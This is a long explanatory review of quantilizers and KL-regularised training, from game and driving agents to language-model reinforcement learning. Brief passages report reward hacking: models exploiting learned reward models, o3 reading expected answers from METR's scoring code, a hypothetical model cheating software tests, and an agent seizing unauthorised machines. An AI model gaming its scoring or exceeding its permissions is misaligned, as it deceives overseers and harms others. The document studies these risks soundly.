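Suppose the quality of human attempts at a task follows a normal distribution. A simple quantilizer draws attempts from a model of human behaviour until one falls in the top fraction q, which takes 1/q draws on average.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average quality (standard deviations above the human mean) | Human attempts at least this good | Draws per decision | KL divergence |
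|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 25 | 10 | 2.3 nats |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 260 | 100 | 4.6 nats |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 2,600 | 1,000 | 6.9 nats |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 1 in 27,000 | 10,000 | 9.2 nats |

Each row requires ten times as much computing as the one above it and allows ten times as much expected harm, while the gain in quality shrinks from 0.91 standard deviations to 0.70 and then 0.59. The value of a standard deviation depends on the task. If people's delivery routes take 100 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 5, the fastest 1% average about 87 minutes. With a standard deviation of 20, they average about 47.

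Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that taking many draws is a poor use of computing. Ten thousand draws narrow the choice by only about 13 bits, or 13 halvings, and a developer would probably gain more from a larger model trained for longer. A commenter suggests training a second model on the selected outputs, so that each later answer takes only one draw. Carey's game-playing quantilizers worked in a similar way. The second model saves computing but only approximates the quantilizer, so the limit on harm becomes approximate too.

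Developers can also start from experts' attempts instead of the general population's. Suppose experts average two standard deviations above the general population and vary half as much. The top 1% of expert attempts then average 3.33 standard deviations above the population mean, almost the same as the top 0.1% of everyone's attempts, and take a tenth of the computing to find. The limit on harm is also a tenth as large, provided that experts' attempts do no more hidden harm on average than other people's.

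Selection works well when the best humans are nearly good enough. Suppose a task needs an attempt three standard deviations above average, which one human attempt in 740 achieves. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 succeeds 13.5% of the time, and one with q = 0.001 always succeeds. If someone can check the results, the first quantilizer can keep trying until it succeeds, but it will draw about 740 samples, as many as an imitator would need. Unlike an imitator, it discards most of the bad attempts before anyone acts on them. If the task needs five standard deviations, one human attempt in 3.5 million is good enough, and even a quantilizer with q = 0.0001 succeeds only 0.3% of the time.

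If no human attempt would ever succeed, no quantilizer over whole attempts will either. But some solutions that nobody would produce in one go are made of steps that some people would take. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and one mathematician in ten would take the right step at each point, so that a complete human attempt succeeds once in 10²⁰ tries. A system that quantilizes each step with q = 0.1 could find the proof every time, if its score ranks the right step above the others. Quantilizing each step can therefore take a system far beyond human performance, but it also weakens the general limit on harm. Density ratios multiply over steps, so the limit for the whole attempt is 10²⁰ times the human average.

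### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. It had learned from expert games and then from *self-play*, practising against versions of itself. Its 37th move in the second game became famous, and Google reported that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it.

Google says only that the estimate is based on its data. The most likely source is the network the team had trained to predict expert moves. If so, the true probability could be quite different, because learned models of human behaviour are least reliable for actions people rarely take.

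If the estimate is right, a system that always plays the move in that position has a density ratio of 10,000 and a KL divergence of 9.2 nats (ln 10,000) on that decision. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would play it at most 1% of the time, even if the move had the top score. A KL-regularised system with the same divergence as the quantilizer, 4.6 nats, could play it up to 57% of the time.

The other 99% of the time, the quantilizer would choose another high-scoring move. If move 37 gave AlphaGo a 60% chance of winning and the alternatives gave it 55%, the quantilizer's chance of winning would fall by about five percentage points. It could still beat most opponents after doing that once, but a system that gave up that much several times a game would be much weaker than AlphaGo.

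Lee's 78th move in the fourth game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance, according to Google, and led to his only win. So people can sometimes find extremely rare moves too. The base distribution can't distinguish a brilliant move from an equally rare blunder; only the score can. The score is reliable in Go because the only aim is to win, so a designer has no reason to avoid move 37. In a task with hidden costs, a designer who wants the system to choose such moves every time has to accept a limit on expected harm as high as 10,000 times the human average.

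### Imitators that beat their teachers

Without using a score, an imitation model can sometimes outperform everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next character in written records of human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained three separate networks, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The networks were not given the rules, the players' ratings or the board position.

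Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three reduced levels of skill. The results depended on *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs. At a temperature of 1, the network plays moves in the proportions it has learned, while close to zero it almost always plays the most likely move. At 0.001, the first two networks both reached a rating of roughly 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points higher should score about 93% of the points, so the first network was far stronger than any of its teachers. The third network did not exceed 1500.

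The improvement comes from averaging out individual mistakes. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the other 60% are split evenly among six different mistakes. A network that copies these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time, while one that always plays the most likely move plays the best move every time, as if the players had taken a vote.

Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature is necessary in their setting. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator's average result is the average of its teachers' results, so it cannot beat the best of them. At low enough temperatures it can beat them all, but only if always playing the most likely move would beat them. This happens if a single teacher knows the right answer but makes random mistakes, or if several teachers are each expert in a different kind of position and guess at random elsewhere.

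The method fails if people make the same mistake. If half the players fall for a trap and 40% find the best move, the low-temperature network plays into the trap every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why the third network didn't improve on its teachers. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random errors, while a 1500 player may lack knowledge that a 2000 player has. In positions that came up often, higher-rated players' moves were less varied, which fits this explanation, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only three groups of players.

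Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games by the network trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the network's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than five points in some. The network also played Stockfish's top choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Many human chess games are decided by one or two serious blunders, so avoiding them can raise a rating a great deal.

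A low-temperature network also departs from the base distribution, because it plays more typically than any real person. If the most likely move has a human probability of 40%, always playing it gives a density ratio of only 2.5, but the ratios multiply over a whole game. The games that Zhang and colleagues analysed lasted 38 moves on average. If people play the most likely move half the time, they will play it on all 38 moves in about one of every 270 billion games.

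This kind of improvement has a limit. A network that always plays the most common move will never play a move like AlphaGo's move 37, because this rule excludes rare brilliant moves as well as rare blunders. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

### Search that stays close to human moves

Pure imitation does worse when skill depends on planning. Jacob and colleagues discuss Maia, a set of chess networks that each imitate players of a particular strength. When sampled at low temperature, the weakest Maia networks seem to play better than the people they copy. The strongest, which learned from players rated 1900 to 1999, is clearly weaker than those players except in very fast games, where people have little time to think ahead. In Go, programs trained purely to imitate top experts have reached only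 a middling expert level.

Jacob and colleagues therefore added search. The adjustable constant described earlier controls how closely the search follows the imitation model. They measured human-likeness by how often the program's most likely move was the one a person had played. Each search considered 50 continuations.

| Players whose moves the program had to predict | Imitation only | Search, best setting | Search, weakest pull towards human play |
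|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Moderate search made the programs both stronger and better at predicting human moves. With some settings, they beat the imitation model in more than 90% of games and still predicted human moves more accurately than it did. This is probably because good players plan, so a program that plans a little resembles them more than an imitation model that doesn't plan. Prediction improved most for the strongest chess players. When the pull towards human play was weaker, the programs predicted human moves less accurately than the imitation model did.

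Jacob and colleagues never tested these programs against people. A 90% win rate corresponds to an advantage of about 380 rating points, and they report that the strongest Maia network is hundreds of points weaker than the players it imitates. The search may therefore have done little more than close that gap. AlphaZero, which learned by self-play without human games, plays chess and Go at a superhuman level, but often in ways people find hard to understand.

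They also tested *no-press Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe and cannot talk to each other. Players give their orders at the same time and often need one another's support, even though only one can win outright. The program used piKL, a version of KL-regularised search designed for simultaneous moves. With a penalty of β = 0.1 on departures from human play, it predicted human orders about as well as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.001, it scored about 5% more and predicted human orders about 6% better than search with no penalty.

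### Playing Diplomacy with people

Human-like play probably helps in Diplomacy because players need to cooperate. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that practises against itself can find a strategy that works against anyone. In a seven-player game, it can instead develop conventions that work only with copies of itself. An earlier program called DORA, which learned entirely by self-play, was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but played the seven-player version badly with anyone except copies of itself.

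Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built an agent called Diplodocus that combines self-play with a model of human players. On each turn it works as follows:

1. It samples up to 30 likely orders for each player.
2. It assumes that the players want to score well but stay close to human play, some much closer than others.
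3. It calculates what such players would do in response to one another.
4. It chooses its own order under a very weak penalty for departing from human play.

Two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, so an equal share of the score would be 14.3%. The people knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The ranks below are among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

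| Agent | Training | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull towards human play | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against an imitation model | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Three expert players also judged the agents' moves without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

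Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. The second-ranked player averaged 25%, but over only 13 games. The result shows that the agent plays at least as well as the experts in this group, and the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

Diplodocus is weaker evidence that an agent can excel while its own play stays close to human play. After the first turn, the KL penalty on its own orders had a weight of β = 0.0001. Under the optimal policy for such a penalty, an order that people give once in 10,000 times becomes as likely as one they nearly always give if it raises the expected score by β × ln 10,000. That is 0.09 percentage points of the score at β = 0.0001, compared with 92 points, almost the entire score, at β = 0.1. Diplodocus could therefore play very unusual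 orders whenever they seemed even slightly better.

Diplodocus did well mostly because it modelled other players as human-like. BRBot had no penalty on its own orders during training, but it trained against human-like opponents and scored 10 points more than DORA. Diplodocus scored another 4 points more than BRBot, which is within the margin of error. In matches among computer agents, where Bakhtin and colleagues could run many more games, Diplodocus did clearly better, scoring 28% to 29% while BRBot scored 18%.

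### Driving among people

Drivers also have to predict one another. If a car is rewarded only for reaching its destination without crashing, driving on the left earns as much reward as driving on the right, as long as every other car does the same. Self-play can therefore produce cars that drive well among copies of themselves but badly among people.

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained simulated cars in 200 nine-second traffic scenes recorded by Waymo's self-driving cars. The cars earned a reward for reaching their goals. One version also received a small penalty for departing from an imitation model trained on 30 minutes of driving. The table gives results in 10,000 new scenes, first with the same system controlling every car and then with it controlling one car among recorded human traffic.

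| System | Reached goal, own copies | Collided, own copies | Reached goal, human traffic | Collided, human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% |
| Self-play only | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% |

The penalty did not worsen the cars' performance among copies of themselves, and it helped considerably in human traffic. In the training scenes, it also reduced the average distance from the human driver's recorded path by about 60%, while lowering the share of goals reached by roughly one percentage point. The penalty helped most where cars had to cross each other's paths. There, cars trained by self-play alone collided 40% to 65% of the time in human traffic. The human-regularised cars collided only 5 to 8 percentage points more often in human traffic than among their own copies, however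 many paths crossed. They kept more distance from other cars and seemed to anticipate them better.

The human-regularised cars also left the road less often than the imitation model, in 4% to 9% of cases compared with 13% to 19%, depending on the scenes. Good performance therefore doesn't require perfect demonstrations, but the result also means that the penalty was weak enough for the reward to override human behaviour.

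Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, using 20 billion steps of simulated experience, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. They varied the amount of human data and compared the results with a leading imitation system. They again tested on 10,000 new scenes with recorded human traffic, and defined success as reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

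| System | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
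| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Regularising self-play with thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the success rate barely changed because the cars left the road more than twice as often. They also drove more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for cars trained by self-play alone. Cornelisse and colleagues regard the slower driving as an improvement, because people do not normally try to arrive as fast as physically possible, but it is a drawback for a designer who cares about speed.

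The imitation system resembled people most closely but caused more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the human-regularised cars. On a standard measure of realism, it scored 0.755, compared with 0.725 for the human-regularised cars and 0.680 for the self-play cars.

Cornelisse and colleagues also measured how severe the collisions were, which is the closest any of these studies came to measuring harm that the reward did not capture. The reward treated a light bump and a serious crash alike. The self-play cars were at fault in 213 collisions, and 23.3% of these (about 50) involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, above which serious injury becomes much more likely. The human-regularised cars were at fault in 62 collisions, and only 2.0% of these (about one) were that severe. The exact figures need some caution, because the paper gives an average change in speed of 2.10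 metres per second for the self-play cars, while its percentages imply at least 2.56. The penalty apparently carried over a human preference that the reward left out, perhaps just by making the cars slower.

None of these cars is a superhuman driver. Even at a 0.6% rate, a car has an at-fault collision in about one of every 170 nine-second scenes, far more often than people do. Some of those collisions may happen only because the recorded cars cannot react. In the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Neither study tested the cars on the road or in a simulator with live human drivers.

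### Building actions from pieces of human movement

In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a stricter method to keep an agent's behaviour close to that of people. They divided recorded human movements into short segments and trained a network to represent them with a limited set of codes, a step called quantization (unrelated to quantilizers). A learning agent then chose a code, and the network turned it into a movement suited to the situation.

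They tested the method on a simulated robot hand that had to open a door, hammer a nail, turn a pen and move a ball, with 25 human demonstrations of each task. Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) later added a second, finer set of codes in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*. The table gives the average success rate over the four tasks for three standard learning algorithms.

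| Learning algorithm | Free choice of movements | Human segments, one set of codes | Human segments, two sets of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 14% | 39% | 68% |
| SAC | 19% | 28% | 32% |
| RLPD | 68% | 52% | 61% |

The restriction helped the two weaker algorithms and hurt the strongest, RLPD. The human segments probably gave the weaker algorithms useful movements that they would otherwise have had to discover. Coordination cannot explain the improvement, because no other person had to predict the robot hand's movements. RLPD could already find good movements, and the restriction ruled some of them out. With one set of codes, its success at hammering fell from 100% to 56%. Results varied widely between training runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

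Longer segments worked better. RLPD's success rate rose from 25% with single-step segments to 52% with nine-step segments. A longer segment keeps human movements in their original order, whereas an agent that chooses each step separately can combine ordinary movements in a strange order.

Guo and colleagues also showed 19 people pairs of videos and asked which one showed a human demonstration. The evaluators wrongly chose the RLPD agent 24% of the time, or 39% when it used human segments. Random guessing would have been wrong half the time. In the study by Luqman and colleagues, 22 evaluators were wrong 43% of the time. Each study had fewer than 100 judgements per agent, so the difference between 39% and 43% could easily be due to chance.

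The unrestricted RLPD agent often opened the door by pressing the handle with the back of its hand. Evaluators found this rude or unnatural, but nobody measured whether it would have damaged a real door. Restricting an agent to human segments doesn't limit how often it uses each one. If people make some damaging movement once in 1,000 attempts and it scores well, the agent could make it every time.

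### Resemblance and hidden cost

In chess, Go and Diplomacy, the score covers everything the designers want, so there is no harm that the score misses. Experiments in these games can therefore measure how much performance a system loses by staying close to human play, but not whether staying close prevents harm. The usual measure of resemblance, the share of human moves a program predicts, is also incomplete. The best chess program predicted 54.3% of the moves made by players rated about 1900, but that figure doesn't show what it would have done in the other 45.7% of positions.

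The form of the penalty also matters for safety. The chess and Go searches and both driving studies effectively penalised KL(p‖s), the direction that barely increases when a system occasionally takes an action no human would. Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form critical, but they measured strength and prediction, which very rare actions hardly affect. All these systems also applied the penalty to each move separately, so the total divergence could keep growing over a game or a drive.

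A direct test would need a score that leaves out some harm people care about, and a system that performs well above human level at the task. Researchers would then record the omitted harm as they loosened the restriction. Carey's computer games and Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations both included a harm that the score left out. But Carey's quantilizers clearly beat imitation only once, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared their systems with a base policy rather than with skilled people.

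## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers used to train language models with a KL penalty that kept their output close to ordinary text. Many have since weakened or dropped it for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. In the few published tests, a weak penalty barely changed average accuracy, and making a model's reasoning readable reduced performance only slightly. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets models do anything their base models could not.

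Most of the evidence comes from open models, because the leading companies publish little about their training. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, notes that the reports on the reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 leave out key details.

### The penalty in training from human feedback

In the older method, the proxy score comes from a reward model trained on people's preferences. The base distribution is usually the model after training on examples of good answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two reasons for staying near this distribution: the reward model learned from similar text, and developers already know that its language is reasonably good.

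*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which the score is given once, at the end of a reply, while the penalty applies to every token. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the penalty for using it is β × ln 2.5, or 0.92β. The penalties for a whole reply add up to β times the logarithm of the reply's density ratio, and the average of this total over replies is the KL penalty.

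This form of the penalty can discourage long replies, because the total tends to grow with each token. That is a drawback for reasoning models, which write out thousands of tokens of working before they answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method called GRPO that handles the penalty separately:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A program or a reward model scores each answer.
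3. The training software works out how many standard deviations each score is above or below the group's average.
4. Training makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely, while a separate term penalises KL divergence from the base.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn one point each, a correct answer counts for +1.73 and a wrong one for −0.58.

### Checked answers and weaker penalties

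The score can be based on whether the model's final answer matches the known answer to a mathematics problem, or whether its code passes a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's developers avoided learned reward models for such tasks because they had seen models exploit them in large-scale training.

DeepSeek-R1 used a weak KL penalty, with β = 0.001. Each nat of divergence from the reference model lowers the score by β, so one extra percentage point of accuracy would offset 10 nats. R1-Zero, a version trained without human examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. That gain would offset more than 600 nats. GRPO also rescales the scores, which weakens the penalty further.

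The developers also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. They explain that a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that the resets balance exploration against stability. With resets, the penalty limits how fast the model moves away from the original but not how far it can eventually go. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that if each period between resets reaches its optimum, the result after i periods is the same as with a penalty of β/i against the original model. This is because each period multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(U/β). R1-Zero's 10,400 steps make 26 periods, so by this rule its final penalty was equivalent to about 0.00004.

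Resets can still be useful when the score comes from a reward model. In the same paper's experiments, they worked better than either a penalty that was weaker from the start or one that weakened gradually to β/i. The paper suggests this is because each reset keeps the model near the region where the reward model was accurate in the previous period.

*DAPO* drops the penalty. It argues that a model's behaviour can change a great deal as it learns to reason at length, so "this restriction is not necessary". The recipe still limits each round of updates, by removing any incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% in one round, but it does not limit the total change, and 18 such rounds could take a token from 1% to 85%. A model trained with this recipe scored 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. This gain is not evidence that removing the penalty helped, because the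 published breakdown covers five other changes and does not test the removal separately.

Other developers have also weakened or removed the penalty. *UloRL* (2025) follows *DAPO* in removing it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by subject, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can give better results. *GLM-5* (2026) removed the penalty from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement", and *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for models that use software tools, set it to zero. Some developers still use it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers also use the penalty with checkable rewards, and *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for research on catalysts, kept it to prevent worse language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs".

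Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They trained a model with GRPO, once without a KL penalty and once with β = 0.001. The two versions were about equally likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but the penalised version solved far fewer problems when given 128 attempts. This is surprising, because a model that stays closer to its base might be expected to keep more of the base's variety. The direction of the penalty may partly explain the result. KL(s‖p) increases very little when a model stops doing something the base did only occasionally, so it does little to protect rare correct solutions. However, that doesn't explain why the penalised version solved fewer problems than the unpenalised one, and Yue and colleagues tested only one penalty strength.

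Closeness to a teacher model has also become important in the last stage of training. *GLM-5* ends with *on-policy distillation*, in which the model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to them. The score for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the model's. The average score is minus the KL divergence of the model from the teacher, so the only objective in this stage is to reduce that distance. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the same technique in place of an earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning. The teachers have already been trained by reinforcement learning, so staying close to them preserves their skills but keeps the model close to human behaviour only if the teachers are close to it.

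### Reasoning that people can read

R1-Zero's developers rewarded correct answers and a simple format but did not otherwise constrain the model's reasoning, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what it could discover. During training, its reasoning grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The reasoning also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The developers think the mixing may come from the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages.

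When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. If 5% of the words are in another language, the model loses 0.05 points, while a correct answer earns a full point. Mixing languages at that rate therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points.

They tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without it, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics performance was about the same, and coding performance fell slightly. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much performance a model loses when it is trained to produce more human-like text. However, it covers only language consistency, and a model could reason entirely in English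 and still be hard to follow.

The developers also gave R1 a more human style before reinforcement learning began. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational way, and another model used these examples to rewrite thousands more. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly above R1-Zero's 77.9%, and outperformed 96.3% of human participants on the programming site Codeforces. The two models' training differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of style, but a readable style did not prevent strong performance.

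A model's human style doesn't mean that its underlying process is human. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tends to write "we" or avoid the first person. The developers say they engineered this style because users like it, and warn that it may lead people to trust the model more than they should.

Style can also drift in ordinary conversation. *GLM-5* reports that models trained only on model-written answers tend to become wordy and formulaic, so its developers included answers by human experts as examples of style and quality. Like R1's language reward, this restores one feature of human writing but does not limit how far the model's output is from human text overall.

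### Whether training goes beyond the base model

Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They let each model attempt each problem k times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct, a measure known as *pass@k*.

An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a base model has a 30% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a test. Its chance is 1% on each problem in another 30% of the test, and zero on the rest. Training raises the chance to 90% in the first group but lowers it to zero in the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45% of the test on average, compared with about 15% for the base model. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solves 50% and the base model about 78%.

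Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. On mathematics, programming and visual problems, the trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, the largest base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but reduced the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

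Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and at least one attempt contained valid reasoning for 24 of them. For the trained model, the figure was 23 out of 25.

They also found that the base model gave fairly high probabilities to the trained model's answers, and concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model. This evidence is weaker because it covers only two problems and because their measure, *perplexity*, is an average per token, so a small difference in perplexity can mean a large difference in the total probability of a long answer.

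The test is about density ratios. A base model that gives every text some probability would eventually solve any problem, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, so a problem can be "beyond the base" only for a limited number of attempts. If the base has an even chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, it succeeds about once in 370 attempts. To solve the problem every time, a trained model needs to make correct answers only about 370 times as likely, which it can do with a KL divergence from the base of about 5.9 nats.

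On one set of competition problems, the base model solved over 40 percentage points more of the problems with 256 attempts than any of its trained versions did with one. A developer with a perfect checker could therefore use best-of-256 on the base model and do much better than the trained model, without making any answer more than 256 times as likely. This method takes more computing and needs a checker that works when nobody knows the answer. Such checkers are possible for proofs and some programs, but not for exam questions that a program marks against an answer key.

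Others disagree that the base model sets the limit. The developers of ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 method, argue that long enough training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same claim for training with a curriculum, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could eventually surpass the base model, and suggest that better exploration might help.

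A curriculum could work by teaching the steps of a hard problem separately. Suppose a solution needs five unusual steps and the base model takes each one 1% of the time. It would find the whole solution about once in 10 billion attempts, so training on that problem alone would almost never produce a success to learn from. But training on easier problems that reward the steps separately might raise each rate to 60%, and the model would then solve the hard problem about 8% of the time. In practice this is a new ability, even though the base model could already take each step.

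The answer affects how much a designer gives up by staying close to the base model. If Yue and colleagues are right about current methods, a cap of a few hundred on the density ratio would allow most of what reinforcement learning achieves. If long training or a good curriculum lets models solve new problems, the cap would exclude those gains. In the five-step example, the solution becomes about 780 million times as likely, far more than the cap would allow.

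Yue and colleagues agree that a model can learn to solve new problems by training on a stronger model's written reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts the two were allowed. The limit they describe therefore comes from the training method, not the size of the network. But a developer who copies a stronger model has changed the reference, and has to ask how that model acquired its abilities and what other habits it has.

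### Why reinforcement learning often stays near the base

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions near the base model, even without a KL penalty, because the model learns from its own answers. Training can only reinforce answers the model already gives at least occasionally, so its behaviour shifts gradually. Supervised fine-tuning on examples written by someone else can move it towards a solution to the same task that is far from the base model.

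Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this for tasks where each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a developer keeps drawing answers from the base model and discards the wrong ones. The resulting system has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any system that is always right. It is also a quantilizer, with q equal to the base model's success rate. They also show that a standard form of reinforcement learning converges to the nearest always-right policy that the model can represent. The proof assumes that the model can represent any mixture of two policies it can represent, which is not generally true of neural networks.

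Their experiments support the idea at a modest scale. With no KL penalty, they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while models that learned the same tasks from examples lost a good deal. KL(p‖s), measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition task and 71% in language models.

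Further experiments tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the model learns from its own answers. Another possible reason was that reinforcement learning, unlike learning by example, pushes the model away from wrong answers. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while a method that used wrong answers from another model forgot about as much as learning from examples. In the image task, a network trained on correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to the base model's behaviour forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning, so distance from that behaviour seems to matter more than the training method.

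*DAPO* and the R1 paper report that their models moved far from where they started. This and the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues can both be true, because they compare different solutions to the same task, and the nearest solution to a hard task may still be far away. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know whether their results hold for the largest models.

Staying close to the base model does not ensure good behaviour if the score rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a base model solves a programming task honestly in 0.1% of attempts, and in another 1% writes code that cheats its way past the tests. The nearest system that always passes the tests will keep the same ratio of cheating to honest solutions, so it will cheat ten times out of eleven. Searching for honest solutions would give a better result than minimising the distance from the base model, even if the search moved further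 away.

### Exact and inexact scores

Staying close to the base model matters less when the score is exact. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. If the designers want nothing except a valid proof, the proxy score and the true value are the same. The covariance between them, which determines whether more optimisation helps, is then the variance of the score and cannot be negative. A proof that no human would have written is just as valid as a familiar one, so a penalty for unusual outputs only makes such proofs harder to find.

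Mathematics is also the field where AI has surpassed people the most. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computers had checked some of the proofs in full.

Even when a proof checker determines the score, the score doesn't cover everything. If the theorem is translated incorrectly into the checker's language, the system may prove something easier than intended. An agent that uses computers to look for a proof can also do damage in the process, such as taking over machines it has no permission to use, and the score will not reflect this damage.

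Checking only the final answer is less reliable. *DAPO* rewrites its problems so that every answer is a whole number, which avoids errors in reading formulas but still rewards a correct number reached by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues examined the hardest AIME problems that the trained model answered correctly and found valid reasoning for only four out of six. Software tests have similar gaps, and the o3 model exploited one by looking up the expected answer in METR's scoring software.

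Training on open-ended work, such as advice or creative writing, usually requires a learned reward model. When R1's developers used one for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while R1's performance on Codeforces fell, so they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, stopping training early had much the same effect on true value as a KL penalty.

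Newer training methods try to improve how answers are scored instead. *GLM-5* combines fixed rules, reward models and language models that write evaluations, because each fails in different ways. It reports that reward models are easier to exploit, while written evaluations are more robust but less consistent. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* replaces conventional reward models with the model's own grading against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves this grading along with the answers. The paper describes the resulting scores as highly robust. But a model that grades its own answers may well fail to notice its mistakes, so an independent check on true value becomes more important.

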